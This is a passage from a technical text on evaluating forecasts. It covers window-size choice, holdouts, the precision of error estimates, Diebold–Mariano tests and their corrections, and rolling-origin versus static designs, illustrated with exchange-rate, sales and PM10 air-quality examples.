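Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, study a closely related choice, the number of observations used to fit the models. When the sample length is fixed, using more observations for fitting leaves fewer forecasts to score. Exchange-rate researchers had used windows of 93, 120 and 216 months, and usually reported results for only one size.

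In simulations with 200 observations, searching all window sizes from 30 to 170 observations at the usual 5% threshold produced false positives 17.5% to 25.3% of the time, depending on the type of test. Trying only five window sizes raised the rate above 13%.

They also worried about the opposite mistake, that a researcher who uses only one window may miss a real improvement, especially if the relationship between the variables changed during the sample. They therefore computed the test statistic for every window from 15% to 85% of the sample, and used either the largest value or the average. When neither model contains the other as a special case, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires a statistic above 1.96 for a single window, 2.75 for the largest value over all windows, and 1.74 for the average.

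Correcting for the search can strengthen a finding as well as weaken it. Rossi and Inoue compared economic models of exchange rates with a forecast of no change, using monthly data from 1973 to 2008. With a window of 120 months, a model based on inflation and output beat the no-change forecast only for Canada and the United Kingdom. Their own tests found much more evidence for the economic models, mostly at smaller windows. They suggest that the relationships were unstable, which would favour models fitted on recent data. Some of their tests were less reliable for multi-step forecasts. In simulations, the test for comparing models when neither is a special case of the other rejected too rarely as the horizon grew, so it could miss real differences.

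### Does withholding data waste it?

Some statisticians object to splitting the sample at all. Francis Diebold, who with Roberto Mariano devised the best-known test for comparing the accuracy of two forecasts, asked why anyone would compare models in this way, since such comparisons "waste data by splitting samples". Inoue and Kilian had argued in 2005 that a test on withheld data has little power to detect whether a predictor has any effect, because it uses only part of the sample.

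Hansen and Timmermann, in *Comment*, a 2015 reply to Diebold, accept this objection when the question is whether a predictor has any effect, which calls for using all the data. But a forecaster who wants to know how accurate a model would have been with the data available at the time has good reason to use a holdout. Including a predictor with a real effect can even make forecasts worse if the effect is so small that the error in estimating it outweighs the benefit.

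They also argue that a holdout protects against a different kind of search, in which a researcher tries many models on the same split. On average, adding k useless predictors lowers the sum of squared errors by kσ² on the fitting data and raises it by kσ² on an equally large set of new data with the same predictor values. Dividing this gap of 2kσ² by σ² gives the penalty of 2k in the AIC.

One simulation study measured how much testing on new data protects against choosing a useless model. It used samples of 50 observations in which no predictor had any effect, tried every model with a given number of predictors, and counted how often at least one beat the benchmark by a fixed margin. A single useless model would exceed that margin 5% of the time on the fitting data. With 25 candidate predictors, at least one model exceeded it on the fitting data more than 70% of the time. On new data, a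 search among four-predictor models reached 5% only when there were 20 candidate predictors, which make 4,845 different models.

The protection depends on comparing the errors directly. Hansen and Timmermann concede that the argument is much weaker for tests that compensate larger models for the error from estimating their extra parameters. The argument also assumes that nobody has searched over the split date.

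The company with 60 months leaves 12 of them out of the model only until the final refit. It needs those months to find out how large its errors are a year ahead. If it only wanted to know whether its price cuts had raised sales, it could use all 60 months. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both the fit and the test error, because a model that fits the past badly but does well on the withheld data is more likely to have been lucky.

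## How precise is an error estimate from one origin?

The company's 12-month test from December 2024 gives one error for each lead time and one average over all of them. If chance events in 2025 had been different, the same method from the same origin would have given a different average. The spread of these possible averages measures how precise the test is, and it depends mostly on how long a shock to sales lasts.

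The company cannot measure that spread from a single origin. It has only one error at six months ahead, and a standard deviation requires at least two. Pooling the 12 errors does not solve the problem, because they are rarely independent. Suppose a competitor opens in March 2025 and permanently takes 15 sales a month. Actual sales from March to December are then 15 a month lower than they would have been, so this one event shifts ten of the 12 errors by the same amount.

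### Two extreme cases

How much this matters can be calculated exactly in two cases with normally distributed shocks. In both, the measure of precision is the relative standard deviation of the MSE (its standard deviation divided by its expected value). A value of 0.4 means the measured MSE is typically about 40% away from its expected value.

In the first case, shocks last one month. The errors are independent, and each has mean zero and variance σ². A squared normal error has an expected value of σ² and a variance of 2σ⁴, so the average of H of them has variance 2σ⁴/H. The relative standard deviation is therefore

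√(2/H)

In the second case, shocks last for ever. The series is a random walk, the forecast is naive, and the error at lead time h is the sum of h shocks with variance σ² each. The expected MSE is the average of σ², 2σ², …, Hσ², which is σ²(H+1)/2. The errors at lead times j and k, with j the shorter, share j shocks, so their covariance is jσ² and the covariance of their squares is 2j²σ⁴. Among the H² ordered pairs of lead times, 2(H−m)+1 have m as the shorter one. Adding up all the covariances gives

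Var(MSE) = (2σ⁴/H²) × Σ m²[2(H−m)+1] = σ⁴(H+1)(H²+H+1)/(3H)

where the sum runs over m from 1 to H. Taking the square root and dividing by the expected MSE gives a relative standard deviation of

2√[(H²+H+1)/(3H(H+1))]

| Lead times in the test (H) | Independent errors | Random walk, naive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 1.17 |
| 12 | 0.41 | 1.16 |
| 28 | 0.27 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 1.15 |

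The last column never falls below 2/√3, or 1.155. A random-walk test of any length gives no more information than one and a half independent errors, so a longer holdout adds almost nothing. The measured MSE is also skewed. In about half of all 12-month tests it would be less than 60% of its expected value, and in about one in twenty it would be more than 3.3 times its expected value. A forecaster who runs one test is therefore more likely to be too confident than too cautious.

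The MAE is less volatile than the MSE because it doesn't square the errors. With 12 independent errors, its relative standard deviation is 0.22. For a true MAE of 10, that is a standard deviation of 2.2, close to the spread of 2 among models A to J. If sales were a random walk, the standard deviation would be almost 6 for the same true MAE.

Most real series lie between the two cases. If shocks fade within two or three months, a 12-month test contains several nearly separate stretches, and lengthening it does help. The signs of the errors give a rough indication of how dependent they are. The heater shop's seasonal naive forecast was too low in all six test months, and six independent errors centred on zero would all have the same sign only 3% of the time. The six errors probably share one cause, the growth in sales since the year before, so they hold much less information than six independent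 errors would.

### More origins and more series

Averaging several separate tests improves precision more than lengthening one test. If the company averages the MSE over K tests with no shocks in common, the relative standard deviation falls by a factor of √K. On a random walk, the relative standard deviation is 1.15 for a single 48-month test and 0.58 for the average of four consecutive 12-month tests over the same months. The 12-month tests also cover only the lead times the company needs. Matching the 0.41 of the independent case would take eight such tests, or eight years of withheld data. Tests with origins one month apart add less precision because neighbouring 12-month tests share 11 months of shocks.

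Few companies can withhold eight years of data, but competitions can get the same gain in precision by using many series. If the 1,001 series of the M-Competition had been independent random walks on a common scale, averaging over them would have cut the relative standard deviation from 1.16 to 0.04. A fixed origin is therefore much less of a weakness in a competition than in a test of one product.

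The gain depends on the series having separate shocks. Let the shocks in any two series have correlation r, and let s be the relative standard deviation for one series. For the average over N series it is

s × √[r² + (1 − r²)/N]

As N grows, this falls toward s × r but never below it. With r = 0.3, the figure for 1,001 random walks is 0.35 instead of 0.04, about the same as for 11 independent ones. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020), which compares OECD and IMF forecasts, allows for this by assuming that common factors such as the global financial crisis affect the errors for all countries to different degrees.

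Precision therefore depends as much on the test dates as on the number of series. All 3,049 products in the M5 had the same 28 test days, so a heatwave or a holiday in those weeks could affect thousands of errors at once. The M3 and M4 series ended on different dates, and Hewamalage and colleagues suggest that a fixed origin may be enough in that case. But different end dates also let information leak between series, and aligning them to prevent this makes the error estimate somewhat less precise.

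A single series can also dominate an average over many. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) reports a group of 47 electricity series that included a nearly constant record of Danish hydro power. Its error measure divides each error by that of a naive forecast on past data, which is close to zero for a nearly constant series. That one series raised the average error of two neural networks to around a million, although their typical errors were unremarkable. Ranking the models on each series and averaging the ranks gave the same conclusion with or without the hydro series.

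On leaderboards for time series foundation models, the number of scores can greatly overstate the evidence. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, calculated the smallest true difference that each of six leaderboards could detect with 80% probability in a test at the 5% level. GIFT-Eval, which has the most entries of the six, scores every model on 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon, but these come from only 28 datasets, and scores from the same dataset tend to rise and fall together. Its smallest detectable difference is 6.8 places in average rank, while the typical gap between neighbours in its top ten is 0.91. Detecting gaps that small would take about 48 times as many datasets.

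Only one leaderboard, BOOM, could separate its leading models. If each of its 2,554 series counts as an independent source, all nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten differ significantly. If series from the same domain count as one source, BOOM has 23 sources and only five of the nine pairs differ significantly. *fev-bench* (2025) publishes a confidence interval for each pair of models, computed by repeatedly resampling its tasks. But its 100 tasks come from 39 families of data, so resampling them one at a time can make the intervals too narrow. Sikder and Pillutla treated each family as one source and found no significant difference between any adjacent models in its top ten.

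Liu and colleagues examined the effect of the number of series by drawing random subsets of the 190 series in TimesX. With 10 to 40 series, the ranges of the models' scores overlapped so much that the choice of series could change the models' ranking. The ranges narrowed as the subsets grew, but some of that narrowing was automatic, because large subsets share most of their series and a subset of 190 is always the full set.

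### How large must an improvement be?

Comparing two methods on the same data is easier than estimating the size of either method's error, because an unforeseeable shock that hits both equally largely drops out of the difference between them. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, makes this argument about forecasters who share much of their information. But some luck always remains. In his example, a survey forecast of inflation has an MSE of 1.80 and a forecast derived from bond prices has 1.92, and the question is whether the survey is "truly superior or merely lucky".

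Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, calculated how much test data it takes to answer that question. He simulated pairs of error series from two models with the same true MSE and found the ratio of their measured MSEs that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time. He varied the number of errors, the correlation between the two models' errors, and the correlation of each model's errors from one period to the next. The table converts his ratios into the percentage by which the better model's MSE must be below the other's.

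| Correlation between models | Correlation between periods | 10 errors | 20 errors | 40 errors | 80 errors | 160 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69% | 54% | 41% | 31% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 69% | 56% | 44% | 34% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 41% | 29% | 21% | 15% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 46% | 34% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 57% | 51% | 45% | 37% | 29% |

Ashley concludes that a 20% improvement typically needs more than 100 test observations to be significant, and that test periods much shorter than 40 are unlikely to be adequate. He counts a ratio of 1.20 as a 20% improvement, which is a 17% reduction on the table's scale. When the competing forecasts have highly correlated errors, the test needs fewer observations because the shared part of the errors cancels in the comparison. It needs more when errors persist from one period to the next, as they normally do in forecasts several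 steps ahead.

With ten errors, a new method would have to cut the MSE by 41% to 69%. The heater shop's seasonal naive forecast cut it by 95%, but sensible methods are seldom that far apart. Ashley's simulated errors all have the same variance, but in a test from one origin the variance usually grows with lead time. The last few errors then dominate the average, which makes the evidence even weaker.

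In the first of the paper's two examples with economic data, a statistical model forecast the quarterly growth of US stock prices over 96 quarters. Its MSE was 16% lower than that of a forecast of no change, which was significant at the 6% level, and 8% lower than that of a forecast of constant growth, which could easily have been luck (p = 0.22).

The second compared two models of US wheat consumption over 16 quarters. One had a 19% lower MSE, and the difference appeared significant at levels between 0.3% and 3% because the models' errors had a correlation of 0.99. But both models made large errors in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the advantage fell to 15% and the median p-value rose to 8%. Ashley considers a significant 19% improvement on 16 observations too good to be true.

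### The Diebold–Mariano test

The standard way to test whether two forecasts are equally accurate comes from Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, published in a journal in 1995. The tester needs P forecasts from each method, all at the same lead time h and from successive origins. For each target date t, the tester computes the difference in squared error, or in any other measure of loss:

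d(t) = e₁(t)² − e₂(t)²

If the methods are equally accurate, d averages zero in the long run. The test statistic divides the observed average, d̄, by an estimate of its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(V/P), with V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

Here γ₀ is the variance of d, and γⱼ is the covariance between values of d that are j periods apart. The sum includes these covariances because forecasts from origins fewer than h periods apart share some shocks. It stops at h−1 because good forecasts from origins further apart share none. In large samples, a DM above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level if nobody has searched over split dates.

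The test can't use the errors from a single origin, because P would be 1 at each lead time, and pooling the lead times breaks the assumption that d has the same mean and variance throughout. For the heaters, the naive forecast's squared error minus the seasonal naive's is −40, 33, 495, 1,064, 2,583 and 3,185 from July to December. These differences increase with lead time, so their average does not estimate a fixed quantity that a longer test would estimate more precisely.

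To test the whole horizon at once, a tester can average the differences over all lead times within each forecast path and then test the averages. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) does this for eight lead times, which leaves one value per year. For inflation, four versions of the test all gave p-values below 0.5%. For GDP, three gave about 5% and the fourth gave 19.2%, so the conclusion depended on how the tester estimated V.

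#### The small-sample correction

The estimate of V tends to be too low in short tests, which makes luck look like skill. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed multiplying DM by

√{[P + 1 − 2h + h(h−1)/P] / P}

and comparing the result with a t distribution with P−1 degrees of freedom, which sets a higher threshold than the normal distribution. For one-step forecasts the factor is close to 1. At h = 12 it is 0.88 with 100 forecasts and 0.52 with 24. A DM of 2.5 from 24 forecasts a year ahead would therefore shrink to 1.3, well short of the 2.07 needed. Collecting those 24 forecasts would take 35 months of withheld data, more than half of the company's series.

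When P equals h, the factor is zero. V then includes every covariance in the sample, and these always cancel to zero because deviations from an average sum to zero. The uncorrected statistic would divide by zero, so the data give no usable estimate of the standard error. A tester with 12 forecasts at 12 months ahead can compute d̄, but this method can't show whether it differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

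The estimate of V can even be negative when P is larger than h. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecasts six steps ahead and got a negative estimate about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% of the time with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which makes the test statistic infinite, so the difference always counts as significant. Harvey and colleagues found that a newer test by Coroneo and Iacone worked best for multi-step forecasts. It uses an estimate of V that can't be negative and thresholds that allow for the estimate's imprecision.

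#### Forty quarters of growth forecasts

Shin and Schor (2026) show how much the choice can matter in *ForeComp*, a paper describing an R package for these tests. They compared forecasts of current-quarter US output growth from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters with a forecast of no change, over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The thresholds in the table follow from the formulas in their paper.

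| Version of the test | Statistic | Threshold at 5% | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
| With the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes |
| V from covariances over a few quarters, normal threshold | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| V from covariances over more quarters, adjusted threshold | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| V from cosine-weighted averages | 1.83 | 2.78 | No |
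| Coroneo and Iacone's test | 1.98 | 2.45 | No |
| Averages of five separate blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 | No |

The third and fourth versions have almost the same statistic but lead to opposite conclusions. The third treats its estimate of V as exact, while the fourth uses a higher threshold because an estimate from 40 quarters is uncertain. Shin and Schor recommend the better-calibrated tests when the two groups disagree. The survey may still be better than assuming no change, and all the tests they ran on the longer period from 1987 to 2016 showed that it was.

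Their simulations explain the recommendation. When two methods are equally accurate, a test at the 5% level should find a difference 5% of the time. With 75 forecasts at 12 steps ahead, the original test found one 16% of the time and the corrected test 10.8%, while the fourth and fifth versions in the table found one 5.2% and 4.5% of the time. With 1,000 forecasts, all four rates were 4.0% or lower.

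Even a well-calibrated test can miss a real difference in accuracy when there are few forecasts. Shin and Schor also simulated pairs in which one method was more accurate, and adjusted every test to the same 5% false positive rate. With 75 forecasts at 12 steps ahead, the tests detected the difference only 5% to 8% of the time, barely above the false positive rate. With 1,000 forecasts, most of them detected it about 60% of the time.

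#### Luck in the fitted parameters

Adding origins does not average out luck in the parameter estimates when every forecast uses the same ones. In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, McCracken (2019) simulated a comparison between a forecast of zero and a forecast equal to the average of the first R observations, estimated once and never updated. The two methods were equally accurate on average over all possible samples. The Diebold–Mariano statistic still found a difference far more than 5% of the time, and the problem generally worsened as the test period grew longer. In any one sample, the fitted average is a little better or worse than usual, and that affects every later forecast. A long test can therefore detect that this particular fitted model is better or worse than zero, but it provides little evidence about the procedure that produced the model.

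This contradicts Diebold's position that the test is valid whenever the loss differences are stationary, since McCracken's are. The problem is that values of d remain correlated however far apart they are. If the model is refitted on a moving window, the correlation eventually dies out, but it still lasts as long as the window.

The tester may also not know the forecaster's parameters, as is usual with surveys. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, therefore look for the largest average difference in accuracy within any short stretch of the test period, where estimation noise has little effect. They apply the test to the Survey of Professional Forecasters and find that the survey beat simple statistical forecasts mainly during recessions and roughly matched them in calmer times. An average over 40 quarters can thus depend heavily on whether they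 include a recession.

#### What a typical user would find

*4Cast Lab* (2026), a paper on an open-source forecasting app, shows how often these tests give a clear result on ordinary data. For each of 59 series from the M4 competition, the app chose one of ten models by cross-validation and compared it on a test set with a simple benchmark, usually the naive forecast.

| Result for the chosen model | One step ahead | 12 steps ahead |
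|---|---|---|
| Lower error than the benchmark | 69% of series | 36% of series |
| Significantly lower | 44% | 8% |
| Significantly higher | 5% | 17% |

At 12 steps ahead, the test could not distinguish the chosen model from the benchmark in three-quarters of the series, even though a table of raw errors would have shown one model with a lower error in each of those series.

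## When does a rolling origin give a different answer?

The company with 60 months of sales gets 12 errors when it forecasts 2025 from December 2024, one at each lead time. It can get more errors from the same withheld year by moving the origin. After forecasting all of 2025 from December, it adds the January figure to the known data and forecasts February to December. It then adds February and forecasts the other ten months, and it continues until it forecasts December from November. This is rolling-origin evaluation. If the company withholds N months and moves the origin one month at a time, the number of forecasts it gets at lead time h is

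N − h + 1

With N = H = 12, it gets 12 forecasts one month ahead, 11 two months ahead and so on, or 78 in total. Only one of the 78 is for 12 months ahead, so the test provides no more evidence at that lead time than a fixed origin would. To get k forecasts at the longest lead time, the company has to withhold

N = H + k − 1

months. Four heavily overlapping forecasts a year ahead take 15 months, which leaves 45 for the first fit.

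The heater shop can roll its origin from June to November of year 2, which gives 21 forecasts instead of six.

| Lead time | Forecasts | Naive, MAE over all origins | Seasonal naive, MAE over all origins | Naive, error from June only | Seasonal naive, error from June only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9.5 | 7.3 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 21.2 | 7.4 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 33.0 | 8.3 | 24 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 44.0 | 8.0 | 33 | 5 |
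| 5 | 2 | 53.0 | 9.5 | 52 | 11 |
| 6 | 1 | 57.0 | 8.0 | 57 | 8 |

At one month ahead, the naive forecast was closer from June alone, but the seasonal naive forecast was more accurate over six origins. At six months ahead, both designs use the same single forecast, so they give the same answer.

Rolling the origin gives 21 seasonal naive forecasts but only six different errors, because the forecast for each month is the previous year's figure for that month, whichever origin it starts from. An average over all 21 forecasts counts December's error six times and July's once.

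Pooling the lead times can also change the result, even when the forecasting method stays the same. On a random walk, the naive forecast's expected squared error averages 6.5σ² over the 12 forecasts from one origin. It averages 4.7σ², or 28% less, over the 78 forecasts of the rolling design, because most of those are for short lead times. A fair comparison of the two designs therefore treats each lead time separately.

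Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, describes a way to get the same number of forecasts at every lead time. For a series of 25 observations and a horizon of three, he moves the origin from observation 15 to observation 22, the last origin with three known values after it. This gives eight forecasts at each lead time but withholds ten observations. Moving the origin from observation 17 to observation 24 instead withholds only eight observations, but gives eight, seven and six forecasts at the three lead times. Svetunkov suggests the second version for short series. Forecast Pro also rolls the origin to the end of the withheld data, so it too produces fewer forecasts at longer lead times.

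### Step size, estimation window and refitting

The origin doesn't have to move one period at a time. With a step of s periods, k forecasts at the longest lead time need

N = H + s × (k − 1)

A small step produces many overlapping forecasts, while a step as long as the horizon produces a few separate test windows. *QuitoBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,290 hourly and ten-minute series, uses a step of one. An hourly series with about 1,536 test hours then has 1,025 test windows at a horizon of 512 hours. The benchmark GIFT-Eval uses a step equal to the horizon and at most 20 windows, so a series with a long horizon may have only one or two. With a step of one, the average depends much less on where the windows happen to start. But only three separate windows of 512 hours fit into 1,536 hours, so the 1,025 overlapping windows contain far less evidence than 1,025 independent ones would.

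The step between origins can also interact with the season. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) tests 30-day forecasts for 38 houses from 48 origins, seven days apart, which takes 30 + 7 × 47 = 359 days. Every origin is a Sunday, so every one-day-ahead forecast is for a Monday. The one-day-ahead score therefore measures only how well the models forecast Mondays, and poor forecasts for Fridays would not affect it. A step of eight days would have fitted 42 origins into the same period, six on each day of the week.

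The forecaster must also choose which data to use for each new fit. An expanding window keeps all the data up to the origin, while a fixed-length window drops the oldest observation each time it adds a new one. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend the expanding window for short series. They expect the choice to matter little for exponential smoothing, which gives old data hardly any weight. They also think that dropping old data may help machine learning models that see only a fixed number of lags. Hosseini and colleagues prefer the fixed-length window when speed matters and the model doesn't need the whole history.

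The model can use new data without a new fit, which Tashman calls updating, as opposed to recalibration. Simple exponential smoothing shows the difference. It keeps a running level and forecasts that level for every future month:

new level = α × latest sales + (1 − α) × old level

Suppose the forecaster has estimated α = 0.3 and the level is 100. If the next month's sales are 120, updating raises the level to 106 and keeps α at 0.3. Recalibration would also re-estimate α with the new month included, which might change it. Forecast Pro's rolling test only updates. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, software for exponential smoothing and ARIMA usually refits at every origin, while users of machine learning models mostly feed in the new data and retrain occasionally.

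### Three designs that papers often confuse

These choices produce tests that measure different things, and the names do not reliably distinguish them. *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability* (West and McCracken, 1995) lists the three schemes that economists use. The recursive scheme refits on an expanding window, and the rolling scheme refits on a fixed-length one. The fixed scheme estimates the parameters once but still feeds later data into the forecasts, so "fixed" refers to the parameters, while the origin moves. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* calls its design rolling-origin evaluation, although it has a single training period that ends before the first origin.

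| Design | Fits per model | Origins | What the error measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed origin | One | One | One complete forecast, made on one date |
| Static split scored from many origins | One | Many | One fitted model that stays in use without refitting |
| Rolling origin with refitting | One per refit date | Many | A procedure that refits the model on a schedule |

The right design depends on how the company will use its model. If it makes a budget forecast every December and never revises it, a fixed origin in December matches that use. If it trains a neural network once a year and gives it the latest sales every month, it needs a static split with forecasts scored from monthly origins. If it refits an exponential smoothing model every month, it should also refit the model monthly in the test.

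Perron and Yamamoto (2018), in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, recommend fitting a model only once when testing whether its accuracy has broken down. A refitted model adapts to the change that caused the breakdown, which hides part of the loss in accuracy the test is meant to detect.

Refitting can take a lot of computing time. To compare ten candidates on 2025, the company needs ten fits with a fixed origin or a static split, and 120 if it refits every month. Exponential smoothing is fast enough that 120 fits are trivial. But if a network took an hour to train, refitting it at each of the 1,025 origins of an hourly series in QuitoBench would take 43 days. Researchers can reduce the computing time by refitting only at some origins and updating at the rest, as long as the real forecasts will follow the same schedule.

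### Why rolling tests are harder to check for leaks

Cutting the file at T prevents leakage in a fixed-origin test, but no single cut works for a rolling one, because January's sales are test data at the December origin and legitimate input at the January origin. According to *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026), at every origin the program must rebuild the data as they stood on that date, keep only the training examples whose outcomes were already known, fit or update the parameters, and store the forecasts so that nobody can alter them later. All methods have to use the same origins, and researchers should report any origins they left out.

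Leaks can also enter through the values that the program treats as the actual outcome. *corrscore* (Nguyen, 2026) presents software for scoring forecasts of the correlations between asset prices. Nguyen wrote it after finding such a leak in his own work. Nobody observes a correlation directly, so the tester computes the outcome from a stretch of returns. Nguyen's earlier program used a stretch that ended near the origin instead of one that started after it. As a result, the naive forecast, which repeats the recent correlation, was compared with largely the same data it came from. The naive forecast looked decisively better than a real forecasting model, but the result was the opposite in the corrected test. The new software always computes the outcome from data after the origin, but it can't check which data the user's forecasting function reads.

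The test of overwriting the withheld block with random numbers also takes more work with a rolling origin. The tester has to overwrite everything after each origin in turn and check that the forecasts made up to that point stay the same, whereas a fixed origin needs only one overwrite. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) uses this method on stock-trading formulas written by language models and gives an example of a mistake that is easy to miss. In NumPy, a Python library for arrays of numbers, a negative position counts back from the end of the array, so a formula that asks for the price 200 days before day 150 gets the 50th price from the end. If the tester has cut the file at T, that price is from before T, so the mistake cannot reveal the test data. A rolling program that holds the whole series in one array would read a price from the last weeks of the test.

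### A reversal at one air-quality station

García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, report a striking case in which the design seemed to change the answer. They forecast the daily concentration of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) one to seven days ahead at a station in Elche, Spain. They used XGBoost, a machine learning method that adds up many small decision trees, and SARIMA, which is ARIMA with seasonal terms. They measured each model's skill against the naive forecast:

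skill(h) = 1 − (model's error at lead time h) / (naive forecast's error at lead time h)

Positive skill means the model beat the naive forecast. The static test fitted XGBoost once on data from 2017 to 2022 and scored it on 325 days of 2023. The rolling test covered 2020 to 2023 in 47 monthly rounds, with an expanding training window.

| Days ahead | XGBoost, static test on 2023 | XGBoost, rolling test on 2020–2023 | SARIMA, rolling test on 2020–2023 |
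|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 to 0.299 at every lead time | −0.192 | 0.027 |
| 3 | | −0.022 | positive |
| 5 to 7 | | 0.067 to 0.137 | 0.203 at day 6, 0.192 at day 7 |

In the static test, XGBoost beat the naive forecast at all seven lead times. In the rolling test, it lost to the naive forecast at one day ahead, where its skill was zero or negative in 34 of the 47 rounds. SARIMA also beat XGBoost at every lead time in the rolling test. García Crespi and colleagues conclude that the static test overstated how useful XGBoost would be in practice.

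However, the two tests also score different periods, and three of the four years in the rolling test do not appear in the static one. In the first rounds, XGBoost had much less training data, fewer than 700 days compared with 1,645 in the static test, because the record has many gaps before 2020. XGBoost might have had positive skill if only the 2023 rounds were scored. García Crespi and colleagues give no static result for SARIMA, so their evidence can't show that the ranking of XGBoost and SARIMA reversed.

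Their published pseudocode contains another possible cause. At origin t, the model receives data up to day t − 1, while the naive forecast uses day t. If the program does the same, the models always had one day less data than the naive forecast. On a random walk, a perfect model with this handicap would have a skill of −0.41 at one day ahead and −0.07 at seven days ahead, so it would look worst at one day ahead, where XGBoost failed. But SARIMA would have had the same handicap, and its skill was still slightly positive.

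### The same dates scored under both designs

Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, asked whether the Elche result was typical. They compared the naive forecast, SARIMA and XGBoost on daily PM10 records from 425 European stations and 365 US monitors. At each station, they tested the models with a static split and with a rolling origin and monthly refits. In both designs, the models forecast one to seven days ahead from the start of each month over the last two years of the record, so the scored dates were the same. The static split therefore also has about 24 origins, so neither design is a true fixed-origin test.

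#### How they measured a change in ranking

They compared the two designs' rankings of the models with Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of models and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose the static split ranks XGBoost first, SARIMA second and the naive forecast third, and the rolling test swaps the first two. One of the three pairs has changed order, so τ is 1/3 and 1 − τ is 2/3. Monahan and da Silva average 1 − τ over the seven lead times and call the result the Protocol Sensitivity Score. It is 0 if the rankings are identical, 2 if they are completely reversed, and about 1 if they are unrelated.

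They also recorded whether the winner changed, meaning that the two designs picked different best models on at least four of the seven lead times. For comparison, they made small changes within each design and refitted all the models. They moved the end of the training data by one or three months in the static split and the refit dates by 15 days in the rolling test, without changing the scored dates.

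| What differed between the two runs | Score, Europe | Winner changed, Europe | Score, US | Winner changed, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design: static split or rolling with refits | 0.801 | 35.3% | 0.772 | 31.5% |
| End of the training data, static split | 0.072 | 0.8% | 0.065 | 1.2% |
| Refit dates, rolling test | 0.230 | 4.9% | 0.237 | 6.3% |

A score of 0.801 means that an average of 1.2 of the three pairs changed order at each lead time, compared with 1.5 for unrelated rankings. The share of stations with a new winner is less certain than the table suggests, because neighbouring stations behave alike. The 95% interval for Europe runs from 22% to 48%. Monahan and da Silva set aside 791 European stations until they had finalised their method. Among these, the winner changed at 20.3% of the background stations and 23.1% of those near traffic or industry.

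With nine models instead of three, the winner changed at 60.2% of the European stations and 67.4% of the US ones, because the top models are more often close in accuracy when there are more candidates. Small changes within a design also changed the winner much more often than with three models, at 16% to 27% of stations. Switching designs still changed the winner more often than adjusting one design did, but the gap was narrower than with three models.

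Many of these changes probably involve models that are almost equally good. Only 83 of the 425 European stations showed a significant difference in accuracy between models, and rankings changed less at those stations than at the others. Monahan and da Silva do not report how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing a model with the wrong design. In the experiment by Cerqueira and others on 3,111 series, failing to pick the best model usually reduced accuracy only slightly.

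#### Was the static model just out of date?

Monahan and da Silva's static split stopped training well before the test period, by 637 days at the median European station, while their rolling test refitted the models up to each origin. To check whether this gap explained the difference in results, they reran the European static split with training data that ended immediately before the test period. The score fell only from 0.801 to 0.773, so the gap explains little of the difference.

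This check removes the gap at the start of the test, but the static model still goes two years without a refit. The check also doesn't settle whether the static SARIMA received the observations between the end of training and each forecast date, which Monahan and da Silva do not specify. If it did not, it would have been forecasting up to two years ahead while the naive forecast used yesterday's value. Some of their results fit this explanation. Rankings differed most at one day ahead, where recent observations matter most, and the static split separated the three models far more clearly than the rolling test did. If the explanation is right, much of the difference between the two tests came from missing inputs and would disappear in a static split that gives its models the latest observations at each origin.

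#### Changing only the dates

In an early version of their comparison, they moved the refit dates by 15 days, which also moved the forecast dates. The score was 0.721, almost as high as the 0.801 from switching designs. When they moved the refit dates but kept the scored dates the same, the score fell to 0.230, so most of the 0.721 came from testing the same procedure on different days.

The cause is the small number of forecasts. With monthly origins over two years, each model has about 24 errors at each lead time, so a single dust storm can determine which of two similar models has the lower average error. A different set of 24 days contains different storms. With nine models, changing the scored dates changed the winner at 85.9% of stations, more often than switching designs did. A rolling test in one paper and a fixed-origin test in another are therefore likely to have different winners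 even if the designs have no effect.

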